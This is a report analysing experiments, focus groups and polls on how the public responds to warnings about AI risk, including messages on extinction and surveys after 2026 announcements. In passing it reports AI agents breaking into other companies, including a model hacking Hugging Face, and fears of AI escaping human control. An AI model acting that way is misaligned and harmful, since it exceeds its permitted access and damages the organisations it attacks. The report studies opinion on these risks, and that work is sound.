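Another 97 participants read what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet, excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One passage compared the possible power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that safety testing works. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers, and on how far users and developers were responsible for harm, did not seem to change.

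Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there was an effect, divided by their probability if there was none. The Bayes factor for the drop in confidence in testing was about 37. Multiplying the earlier odds of an effect by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. Someone who thought a change as likely as not should therefore now be about 97 per cent sure of it, and a sceptic who put the odds at ten to one against should be about 79 per cent sure.

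Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that there was no effect. The answers about the replacement of workers were about seven times as probable if the packet had no effect as if it had one. The Bayes factor for opinions about AI's effect on society was 147,324, which leaves hardly any doubt that those opinions changed, but a Bayes factor does not measure how much they changed.

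The result on safety testing is less secure than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues compared the 97 Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, and asked different questions about testing before and after the packet, always in the same order. If the second set tended to draw more pessimistic answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people read. Readers of the neutral packets answered the same two sets, so comparing the two groups' changes would show whether the questions alone explain the fall. The result on AI's overall effect on society does not have this problem, because participants answered the same question both times.

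If the drop is real, it would be a problem for companies that want people to prepare. A warning that lowers hospital managers' trust in testing may also weaken their belief that defences will work, which Witte calls response efficacy. The drop would also be a problem for the slow reading, because a rule that no company may release a model until it passes a safety test will appeal only to people who trust the test. Readers who have lost that trust may conclude that a ban is the only safe course, or that nothing can be done.

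They could also respond by demanding better tests, which would be reasonable if the existing ones are poor. Hou and colleagues did not ask about bans, conditions or defences, so their data cannot distinguish these reactions. Testing is only one kind of defence, and a manager who doubts that a developer's tests will stop criminals from misusing a model can still see value in fixing the flaws in her own network.

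### From worry to policy

Hou and colleagues chose alarming articles partly because an earlier American experiment had shown that such texts can shift opinion. In that experiment, run in May 2024, 877 people read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI to jobs, health care, public safety and education. Another 829 read a similar article on the benefits of AI in the same areas, and 1,330 read only a short definition of AI.

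On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and their support for developing it further by 0.67. It raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. The article about benefits raised expectations by 0.40 and support for development by 0.24, but did not lower the importance people gave to regulation. These effects may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but could not filter those who had no article to read in the same way.

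Even so, the content and length of a text seem to affect how people react. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* used a single sentence for each of its "Pandora's box" and "social progress" frames. Support for developing AI was 59 per cent among people who read the hopeful sentence and 55 per cent among those who read the frightening one.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar gap between belief and policy. They gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either a short positive or negative text about AI and the environment, or no text. The positive text described how AI could save energy in buildings, and the negative one described how much electricity AI consumes. Participants answered on scales from -100 to 100.

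The negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, from a slightly favourable average of 8.5 in the control group. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by only 5 points. That increase was significant in a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction, but would narrowly have missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. Support in the control group already averaged 42, so many people favoured regulation without reading a warning.

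The effects on behaviour were inconsistent. People who read the negative text said they would use AI less in future, by 9 points, but they were no less willing to choose an AI-enabled thermostat over a traditional one. The positive text made people more willing to choose the AI-enabled thermostat and to pay for a chatbot subscription, although the text was about energy efficiency in buildings, not chatbots. This gives some support to the suspicion behind the sales-pitch reading, that favourable publicity about one kind of AI can help sell another, but it does not show that a warning has the same effect.

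*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on policy demands. In late 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about automation and AI. Some read a three-paragraph statement from an imaginary politician, and a control group read none. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined both predictions and both promises.

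In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But when people chose among specific policies, all three statements slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Raising the subject may have been enough to make people want something done, whatever the politician said about it. Support for a tax on robots, however, was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

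Battiston and colleagues also offered participants a choice of three real petitions on Change.org. Overall, politicians' statements made people less willing to sign, by about 3 percentage points for the optimistic and balanced versions. Although 43 per cent of all participants said they intended to sign a petition, only about 3 per cent did. Of those who signed, 52 per cent chose the petition that asked the government both to promote AI and to protect workers, 36 per cent chose the pessimistic one and 12 per cent the optimistic one.

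Nearly all the other figures here record what people said moments after reading, so the gap between 43 and 3 per cent is a reason to treat them with care. None of these experiments followed up with participants weeks later, though Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such a change in responses tended to last. Many of the samples also came from Prolific, whose users are typically unrepresentative in age and education, as Hou and colleagues note.

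Most participants also read only one side, whereas sceptics and rivals would answer a real announcement. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement comes closest to a warning with a reply. It had about 60 per cent of the pessimistic statement's effect on demand for intervention, so a warning may have considerably less effect when people also hear the other side. But the balanced statement also contained different policy promises, which could explain some of the difference.

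### The missing test of speaker and remedy

No published experiment appears to have given everyone the same capability warning and varied only the action it recommends. In such an experiment, one group would read that the company wants the technology stopped, another that it wants development to slow down, and a third that it wants people to prepare. This would be the most direct test of how far people's interpretation of a warning depends on its wording, and so of whether companies can control that interpretation.

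Battiston and colleagues varied the prediction and the promised policy together. Their pessimistic statement increased the demand for intervention, but the cause could have been the forecast of lost jobs, the promise to protect workers, or both.

In an experiment for a master's dissertation, 1,200 Americans read either one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI or no article. All three articles explained that AI might cause a disaster through misuse or by escaping control. One covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The article that covered only the dangers raised perceived risk the most and led to the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles increased support for regulation by a federal agency by about the same amount, compared with no article. The hopeful article caused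 less fear but seemed to make up for it by persuading people that regulation would work.

If that holds up, describing only the danger moves people towards supporting a pause, while evidence of workable solutions produces just as much support for regulation with less alarm. Witte's theory would predict something similar. But the student described the work as highly imperfect, with too many tests and too few firm hypotheses. The articles also differed in tone and credibility, and the experiment varied the amount of information about solutions but did not compare different recommended actions.

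Researchers have done more to test whether the speaker matters. Brodeur and colleagues attributed each of their texts to either a scientist or a journalist, which affected only one of many outcomes, a preference about fridges. The source of an AI warning may still matter, because the journalist in this experiment was reporting scientists' findings and neither speaker was selling AI, so readers had little reason to trust one more than the other. Cheap talk theory predicts that the source matters mainly when one speaker has more to gain than another.

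Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, compared warnings from an AI company with warnings from five other sources: an AI, scientists, a government, a traditional news outlet and a popular science commentator. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults looked for 40 seconds at a mock post from one of these sources on the social network Weibo about a risk from AI. Zhang measured the post's credibility, people's fear of AI, and their trust in AI and in science. This design can show whether people believe a company that warns about its own industry, but not what they think the company wants or which policy they would support as a result.

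In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) randomly varied the content and source of a message in a representative American survey, then measured support for regulating AI. The messages were about racial bias in decisions, automation at work and the social effects of language models, so even this experiment did not test a warning that a model had a dangerous new ability.

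Outside controlled experiments, the speaker and the content tend to change together. In the focus groups for Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the script became much more persuasive after the researchers replaced references to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Either removing the executives or adding a real incident could explain the improvement.

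A direct test would not be difficult. All participants could read the sentence about a model that can break into a typical hospital network in under an hour, followed by either a call to stop, a call to slow down, advice to prepare, or nothing. The researchers would tell half the participants that the developer wrote it and the other half that a university laboratory with no product to sell did. They would then ask what the speaker wants, with "to sell its product" among the possible answers, before asking which policies participants support. With about 390 people in each of the eight groups, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. The total of roughly 3,100 people is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment.

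## Tests of which messages and messengers persuade

Since late 2025, campaign groups and research firms have tested ready-made messages warning about AI on several thousand people in the United States and Britain. Messages about extinction usually scored badly, while an account of a real break-in and proposals for specific safeguards did better. But most of these tests measured how much people liked a message, not whether it changed their minds.

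### How dial tests and MaxDiff work

In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial, or move a slider, to show how persuasive they find it from moment to moment. *UK Compass*, a study of British attitudes to AI by the research firms Diffusion and CPS Insights, used a slider that ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50. Participants had to move it at least once every two seconds. The researchers averaged the scores to see which words people reacted to. For example, the average rose by 11.6 points in eight seconds when a message about copyright reached the phrase "that's not progress; it's robbery".

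A falling score is harder to interpret. Two groups' scores fell below 50 when a message about workers' rights described global corporations replacing British workers with AI. The researchers concluded that these listeners disliked the prospect, not the message. But when the average score for a message about runaway AI fell to 49.7, they took this as a sign of disagreement. Any warning describes something unpleasant, so dial tests may underrate warnings compared with cheerful promises.

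In maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, each question shows people a few messages from a longer list and asks them to pick the most and least compelling. This helps with people who would otherwise give every message the same high rating. In the invented example below, 100 people each see the same four messages. A message's score is the number of people who chose it as most compelling minus the number who chose it as least compelling.

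| Subject of the message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15 |
| Weapons | 20 | 25 | -5 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | -40 |

Everyone picks one winner and one loser, so the scores add up to zero and some messages must score below zero, however good they all are. Suppose the four messages would get 30, 28, 26 and 24 per cent of people in one city to sign a petition, but only 4, 3, 2 and 1 per cent in another. If people in the two cities make the same choices, MaxDiff will produce the same table for both. The extinction message's score would probably rise if the researchers swapped the jobs message for a duller one, even though nobody would have become more worried about extinction. MaxDiff also has no comparison group that reads no messages, so it cannot show whether any message changed anyone's mind.

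People are also poor at predicting which messages persuade. AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* describes a study of 172 political messages by the Yale political scientist Joshua Kalla and three colleagues. Political professionals and members of the public both did barely better than chance at picking the more effective messages. A MaxDiff respondent who says which message would make her sign a petition is also making a prediction, though only about her own behavior.

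A more encouraging review of earlier research, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their own attitudes. But O'Keefe (2019), in *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures*, argued that such correlations do not show campaigners which message will persuade the most people. For instance, people who already favour AI regulation will tend to rate most messages for it more highly than opponents do. That alone produces a correlation, even if the highest-rated message changes no more minds than the others.

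Messages may differ little in how much they persuade. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. On average, the choice made little difference. One message could therefore score much higher than another on a MaxDiff test but persuade hardly more people.

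### Jobs first, extinction last

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which works to engage the public on AI risks, joined the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations to find out which dangers would get Americans to take political action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports the results of their MaxDiff test with 1,063 people. The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages, and so saw a typical message about three times.

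Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Weapons came in the middle and existential risk came last. In the detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues summarise it as doing worst in every group.

With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can noticeably lower a theme's average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message, in which a user says that an AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was zero, the middle of the scale. The three messages about existential risk may also have been weak examples of that theme.

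A high score may not lead to action either. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, far more people said they would sign a petition than actually did.

The organisations that produced the study want stronger AI regulation. They also regard extinction as a real possibility, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to perform poorly. But the result supports their advice that campaigns should begin with everyday harms, and Blue State runs campaigns as a business.

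The ranking is of limited use to AI companies, because a company whose new model can break into hospital networks cannot warn about jobs or children instead. The company still decides whom to quote and what evidence to offer, and focus groups in the summer of 2026 came closer to testing the effects of those decisions.

### Executives' warnings and a real break-in

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants used dials to rate a script in favour of AI safety rules. The first script's case for taking catastrophic risks seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run companies that make the technology, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly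 convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of an OpenAI model hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. People in the first round had treated catastrophic risks as conjecture, but the second script made those risks seem plausible. Engagious calls the effect on persuasion "sizable".

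This is to be expected if listeners discount claims from people with something to gain, because the victim of a break-in can confirm that it happened. Party loyalty is a less obvious explanation for the conservatives' doubts, since Musk campaigned for Donald Trump in 2024.

The comparison is weak, however. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, and focus groups are small. The second script also differed in other ways. It admitted that AI dangers sound like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better.

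It also turned an appeal to authority into a story, and the most compelling story in Tabi Ward's experiment was hypothetical. To find out whether it matters that the break-in really happened, researchers would have to compare the account of it with an equally vivid story presented as hypothetical.

Engagious, which also runs monthly focus groups of swing voters with Axios and the research company Sago, does not name a client for this work. In its memo, it recommends a storyline for winning support for safety rules, so the client probably wanted such rules. Engagious also tested an opposing script full of optimistic claims about AI. Participants found it unconvincing, but AI companies might have written a better one.

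Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed American voters statements by five public figures without naming the speakers. A full test for a source effect would also need reactions to the same statements with the speakers named. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44 per cent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Thirty-eight per cent agreed with Altman's prediction of faster scientific progress. The lowest share, 32 per cent, agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created.

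Showing a second group the same statements with the names attached would have shown how much the speaker matters. But none of the five statements was a capability warning. The Institute for Family Studies, which published the survey, has publicly opposed federal attempts to block state AI laws. Toscano and Stone report that they tried to word their questions neutrally, and that several respondents complained of a bias in favour of AI.

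### Fear of death or disbelief

Trippenbach and colleagues have another explanation for the failure of extinction messages. They draw on terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. They argue that a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention, but that most people will then dismiss it. They add that people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI.

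The study's own results fit poorly with the idea that people avoid the subject of death. Weapons of mass destruction also threaten mass death, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality. When focus groups discussed children, participants repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion. They explain this exception by saying that many people still remembered the Second World War, which suggests that familiarity matters more than death does.

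In Britain, people who rejected warnings about losing control of AI mostly did so because they did not believe them. In one of the five focus groups that Diffusion held for *UK Compass* in April 2026, one participant compared such warnings to the Y2K scare, and another thought people could simply unplug the AI. Terror management theorists could interpret these remarks as denial driven by fear. If so, people should resist the warnings harder as the danger becomes more real, whereas people who merely find the warnings far-fetched should start to take them seriously. The Engagious groups fit the second prediction better.

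Time to think also seems to help the message about runaway AI. Of the five messages in *UK Compass*, it had the lowest dial score both after ten seconds (53.9) and at the end (66.1). It recovered when people rated the messages again after reflection, reaching 77 among the "Alarmed Populists", the most worried fifth of the public. An upbeat message about innovation started highest, at 62.5, but had the lowest rating after reflection, at 67.1.

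Some people will accept a warning about extinction even when the speaker states it as bluntly as possible. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at Soares's talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Kestin and took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

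The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from wide bands and the median moved up by one band. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

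People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are not typical. Before the talk, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and unpersuaded listeners may have been more likely to skip the second. Soares was measuring the success of his own talk, and he is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about this danger. Three Harvard-linked organisations hosted the event, and the paper mentions no separate funding for the survey.

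The wider public response in 2026 supports Trippenbach and colleagues' practical advice better than their psychological claims. They had argued that three years of prominent extinction warnings produced no mass movement and very few online searches for "AI extinction". Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI rose in importance more than any other issue in the year to January 2026, though it still ranked only 29th of 39.

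In the June survey for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 84 per cent of likely American voters agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure it is addressed. The statement combined two claims, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are shown. But only 7 per cent disagreed, which is evidence against the idea that most people refuse to consider the danger.

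However, Americans often organised over more immediate concerns. A forum post from 2026, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, counts more than 800 community groups in 49 states that oppose data centres because of water use, electricity bills and profits for shareholders. Their number more than doubled in the first three months of the year.

### Specific safeguards and "more regulation"

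In the first Engagious round, participants backed six proposals for reducing catastrophic AI risks whether or not they worried about those risks, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". Conservatives, who distrusted bureaucracy, accepted these measures more readily than "more regulation". Liberals liked them too, but some doubted their response efficacy, in Witte's terms, because they expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly.

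The British dial scores also suggest that proposing a concrete remedy helps. One message in *UK Compass* called for an independent regulator with legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe AI systems. The researchers had sorted the public into six groups by attitude, and scores rose by 11 to 18 points in every group during the 12 seconds when listeners heard this proposal. The gap between the most and least favourable groups shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7.

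Diffusion concludes that messages do best when they name who is responsible, a concrete harm and a clear remedy, but five messages on different subjects are too few to establish that. Four of them followed the "values, villain, vision" structure that the firm recommends, but one of those four, the message about runaway AI, had low dial scores. The study's methodology section lists the firms that ran the survey but no funder. Diffusion also advises politicians, campaigners and donors on how to win support for regulation, so it is not neutral about which messages should succeed.

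The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) tested how far support for federal oversight of AI depends on how the question is framed. Across eight questions to 1,007 likely voters, support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent, and the Institute concludes that it holds up under different framings. But the questions also describe different policies, so the 19-point range does not isolate the effect of wording. The question with the lowest support was about government tests of national-security risks, and it included the critics' argument that testing could slow American AI development. The question with the highest support compared mandatory guardrails with no regulation, and it mentioned bioweapons and AI that evades human control but no drawbacks of the rules.

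The AI Policy Institute wrote its own poll questions and has an interest in the answers. *New Polling* (2026) describes the Institute's mission as educating policymakers and the public about the urgent need for AI oversight, and the Institute has a sister organisation that campaigns for AI policies. In 2023 the Institute paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and the results were similar. This is evidence that the Institute's samples are sound, but it does not show that the questions are neutral.

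The Institute's most useful comparisons offered people the same option twice, against different alternatives. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose to ban the data centre. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet rules on safety, security and job protection, only 38 per cent chose the identically worded ban. Similarly, voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred mandatory guardrails to the ban by 66 to 21.

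Many people who choose a ban would apparently accept conditions instead if offered them. A warning that proposes a credible safeguard may therefore produce fewer demands to stop than one that mentions no safeguard. However, these voters were comparing policies and had not just read a warning.

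## What polls show people want after warnings

After a year of warnings and break-ins, most Americans want AI development to slow down but not stop, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026). Most also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They are concerned about jobs but optimistic about scientific advances.

The CBS result shows what people want to happen to AI, not how they interpret warnings about it. Someone who favours a slowdown may have understood Anthropic to be asking for one, or may have taken the warning as an advertisement, disbelieved it and wanted a slowdown anyway. Polls can therefore test the four readings only indirectly, by showing which response people prefer once warnings are in the news.

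### A slowdown with conditions

For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Forty-seven per cent wanted them to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. The remaining 23 per cent chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

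Even the 30 per cent chose only a temporary ban, which would end once someone can evaluate the systems. Their choice falls somewhere between stopping AI and slowing it. A permanent ban would probably have attracted fewer people.

Safety rules were more popular than either a slowdown or a stop. Eighty-six per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, and 9 per cent opposed it. Only 14 per cent did not support the standards, so more than half of the 30 per cent who chose a stop (at least 16 points) must have supported them. These people would apparently also back a system of conditions, much like the voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey who stopped supporting a ban when a regulated alternative was available. At least nine points of the 86 came from people who had asked for neither a slowdown nor a stop.

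The prepare reading is harder to find in these figures. Ninety-one per cent told Quinnipiac that it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, but a guardrail could be a condition on companies or a defence against their products. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. These people may also want hospitals to repair their networks this week, but pollsters cannot tell that from questions about pace and priorities. Preparing is compatible with any speed of development, so they would have to ask about it separately.

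The public's fears also differ somewhat from the most dramatic warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The phrase "could potentially" covers even remote possibilities, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Warnings like the one about Mythos, which focused on what attackers could do with the model, match the more common fear.

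Few people trust the AI company leaders who issue these warnings. Seventy-four per cent said they had not much trust in them or none at all, and only 3 per cent had a lot. Since 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, at least 47 per cent must be both concerned and distrustful. The sales-pitch reading cannot fully explain this group's views. Their concern may have come from scientists, films or the break-ins, or they may distrust the companies because they believe they are building something dangerous.

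### Before and after the warnings of 2026

The share of American adults who say AI is advancing too quickly barely changed during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63 per cent in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. YouGov (2026) found 65 per cent around 1 June, eight weeks after the announcement. AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 adults found 64 per cent between 24 and 28 September, after the break-ins, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown.

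Comparing results from different pollsters is risky. Pew, for instance, recorded 16 per cent as not sure, and some of those people might have picked "too quickly" if another pollster had pressed them. Such differences could easily mask a shift of a few points, but they could mask a surge of 15 points only if they happened to cancel it almost exactly.

The gap between the parties may be growing even though the total is stable. In YouGov's poll, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September, AP-NORC found 76 and 54 per cent. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) notes that President Trump had opposed a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the polls also differ on age, which suggests that the change in the party gap may have causes unrelated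 to Trump. YouGov found adults under 45 less concerned about the pace than older adults, whereas AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60.

Quinnipiac offers a cleaner comparison because it repeated one question word for word. In its March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, 53 per cent did. Both times, 34 per cent expected more good than harm. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin for the difference is about 3.3 × √2, or 4.7 points, so the true change in the share expecting more harm probably lay between a fall of seven points and a rise of three.

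Other similar-looking figures from the two polls are not comparable. In March, 80 per cent were concerned "about AI", and in September, 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival. This difference does not show that concern fell, because the September question named a far more extreme danger. Even so, 38 per cent were "very concerned" in both polls.

The larger change came before Mythos. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent. The share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent, and the share of employed people who worried that it would make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21 to 30 per cent. People also used AI more, with the share who had researched a topic with it rising from 37 to 51 per cent. So when Anthropic issued its warning in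 April 2026, the public had already become more negative about AI, partly because of concerns about work, even as they used it more.

Pew's longest series suggests an even earlier shift. Pew Research Center (2026) has regularly asked whether people feel more excited or more concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, or both equally.

| Date of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
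|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The open letter about a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction both appeared in those months, so they are the best candidates for warnings that changed national opinion. But those were also the first eight months of ChatGPT, when millions of people tried a capable chatbot for the first time and news coverage of AI grew sharply. The warnings, the arrival of ChatGPT, or both could explain the timing of the increase.

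After 2023, the share of people who were mainly concerned stayed within two percentage points of its 2023 level, through the release of GPT-2's far more powerful successors and the announcement of Mythos. Almost half still gave another answer, so concern had room to rise. Expectations about jobs did worsen. In June 2026, 71 per cent predicted fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in August 2024.

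In Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, attitudes towards AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026). This trend differs from Pew's, but the two need not match because Gallup asks about AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs. A yearly survey also cannot separate reactions to Mythos from reactions to layoffs the month before.

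### The same people, four months apart

Most polls interview a new sample each time, and two samples will differ a little by chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania reduced this problem by going back to the same people. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 1,330 adults answered questions between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with 1,241 taking part both times. Mythos and Anthropic's call for a way to pause AI development both came between the two waves. The second wave ended two days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies.

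Interviewing the same people twice makes small changes easier to detect. Someone who is gloomy about AI in March will usually be gloomy in June too, so her outlook cancels out when researchers subtract one answer from the other. If *r* is the correlation between people's answers in the two waves, the margin of error for the change is roughly √(1 − *r*) times what it would be with two separate samples. The correlation for answers about data centres was 0.55, which implies a margin about a third smaller, but the actual margin for the change in opposition to them was about a quarter smaller.

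| Opinion | Feb–March | June–July | Change among people interviewed twice | 95% range for that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% | 39% | -1.4 points | -5.1 to +2.3 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +3.4 points | -0.3 to +7.1 |
| Opposes new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +12.5 points | +9.0 to +16.1 |

Only opposition to data centres rose by more than chance could explain. This shows that the panel could detect a large change, which helps in interpreting the other two results. Pessimism about AI's effect on the country almost certainly did not rise by more than two or three points. Demand for regulation may have risen modestly, since the data are consistent with anything from no change to a rise of seven points.

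Pessimism may have stayed flat partly because many people never noticed the warning, so its wording could not have swayed them. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78 per cent in the first wave and 76 per cent in the second. The announcement alarmed security experts and governments, but it apparently did not make the average American feel that AI was in the news more than before. Similarly, most people in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in.

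In the Annenberg survey, 69 per cent of respondents expected AI to harm privacy and data security over the next ten years, the worst result among 13 areas that included jobs and children's safety. Privacy and data security is also the area closest to what Anthropic said about Mythos. But Annenberg asked about it only in the second wave, so it is unknown whether the figure was lower before the announcement.

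The panel and Quinnipiac's pair of polls measure the combined effect of everything that happened between surveys, including layoffs, electricity bills, new products and people's own experience with chatbots, so they can't isolate the effect of one warning. If the Mythos announcement made people three points more pessimistic and a useful new assistant made them three points less pessimistic, the panel would show no change. Some effects may also have faded before anyone measured them, since Annenberg's first wave ended 18 days before the announcement and its second began ten weeks after it.

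Researchers can partly solve this problem when a company happens to issue a warning midway through a survey. They can compare people who answered the day before the warning with people who answered the day after, since little else will have changed overnight. They would still need to check that the two groups are alike, because people who respond to a pollster's first message tend to differ from those who respond only after reminders.

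### How wording changes the answer

Polls about a pause in AI development have varied widely since the idea became prominent. In the spring of 2023, after the open letter, YouGov found that between 58 and 61 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put support at 51 per cent. In Existential Risk Observatory's small April survey, support started at only 24 per cent. People could therefore have cited a poll to claim that the public was either for or against a pause. The samples differed as well as the questions, so wording does not account for the whole gap.

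How to interpret a poll depends heavily on whether people could support several policies at once. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter, later surveyed Americans about advanced AI. It reported that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Those shares total well over 100 per cent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a third of respondents supported both policies, even though an immediate pause would leave no development to regulate.

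Those people may not be confused, since someone who wants more caution will say yes to each cautious proposal a pollster offers. Quinnipiac made people choose, and only 30 per cent picked a stop. The two questions also set different conditions for resuming. Quinnipiac's stop would last until safety can be *evaluated*, and the Institute's pause until safety is *proven*. The Institute's pause was about twice as popular despite its stricter condition, which suggests that the question format mattered more than the condition.

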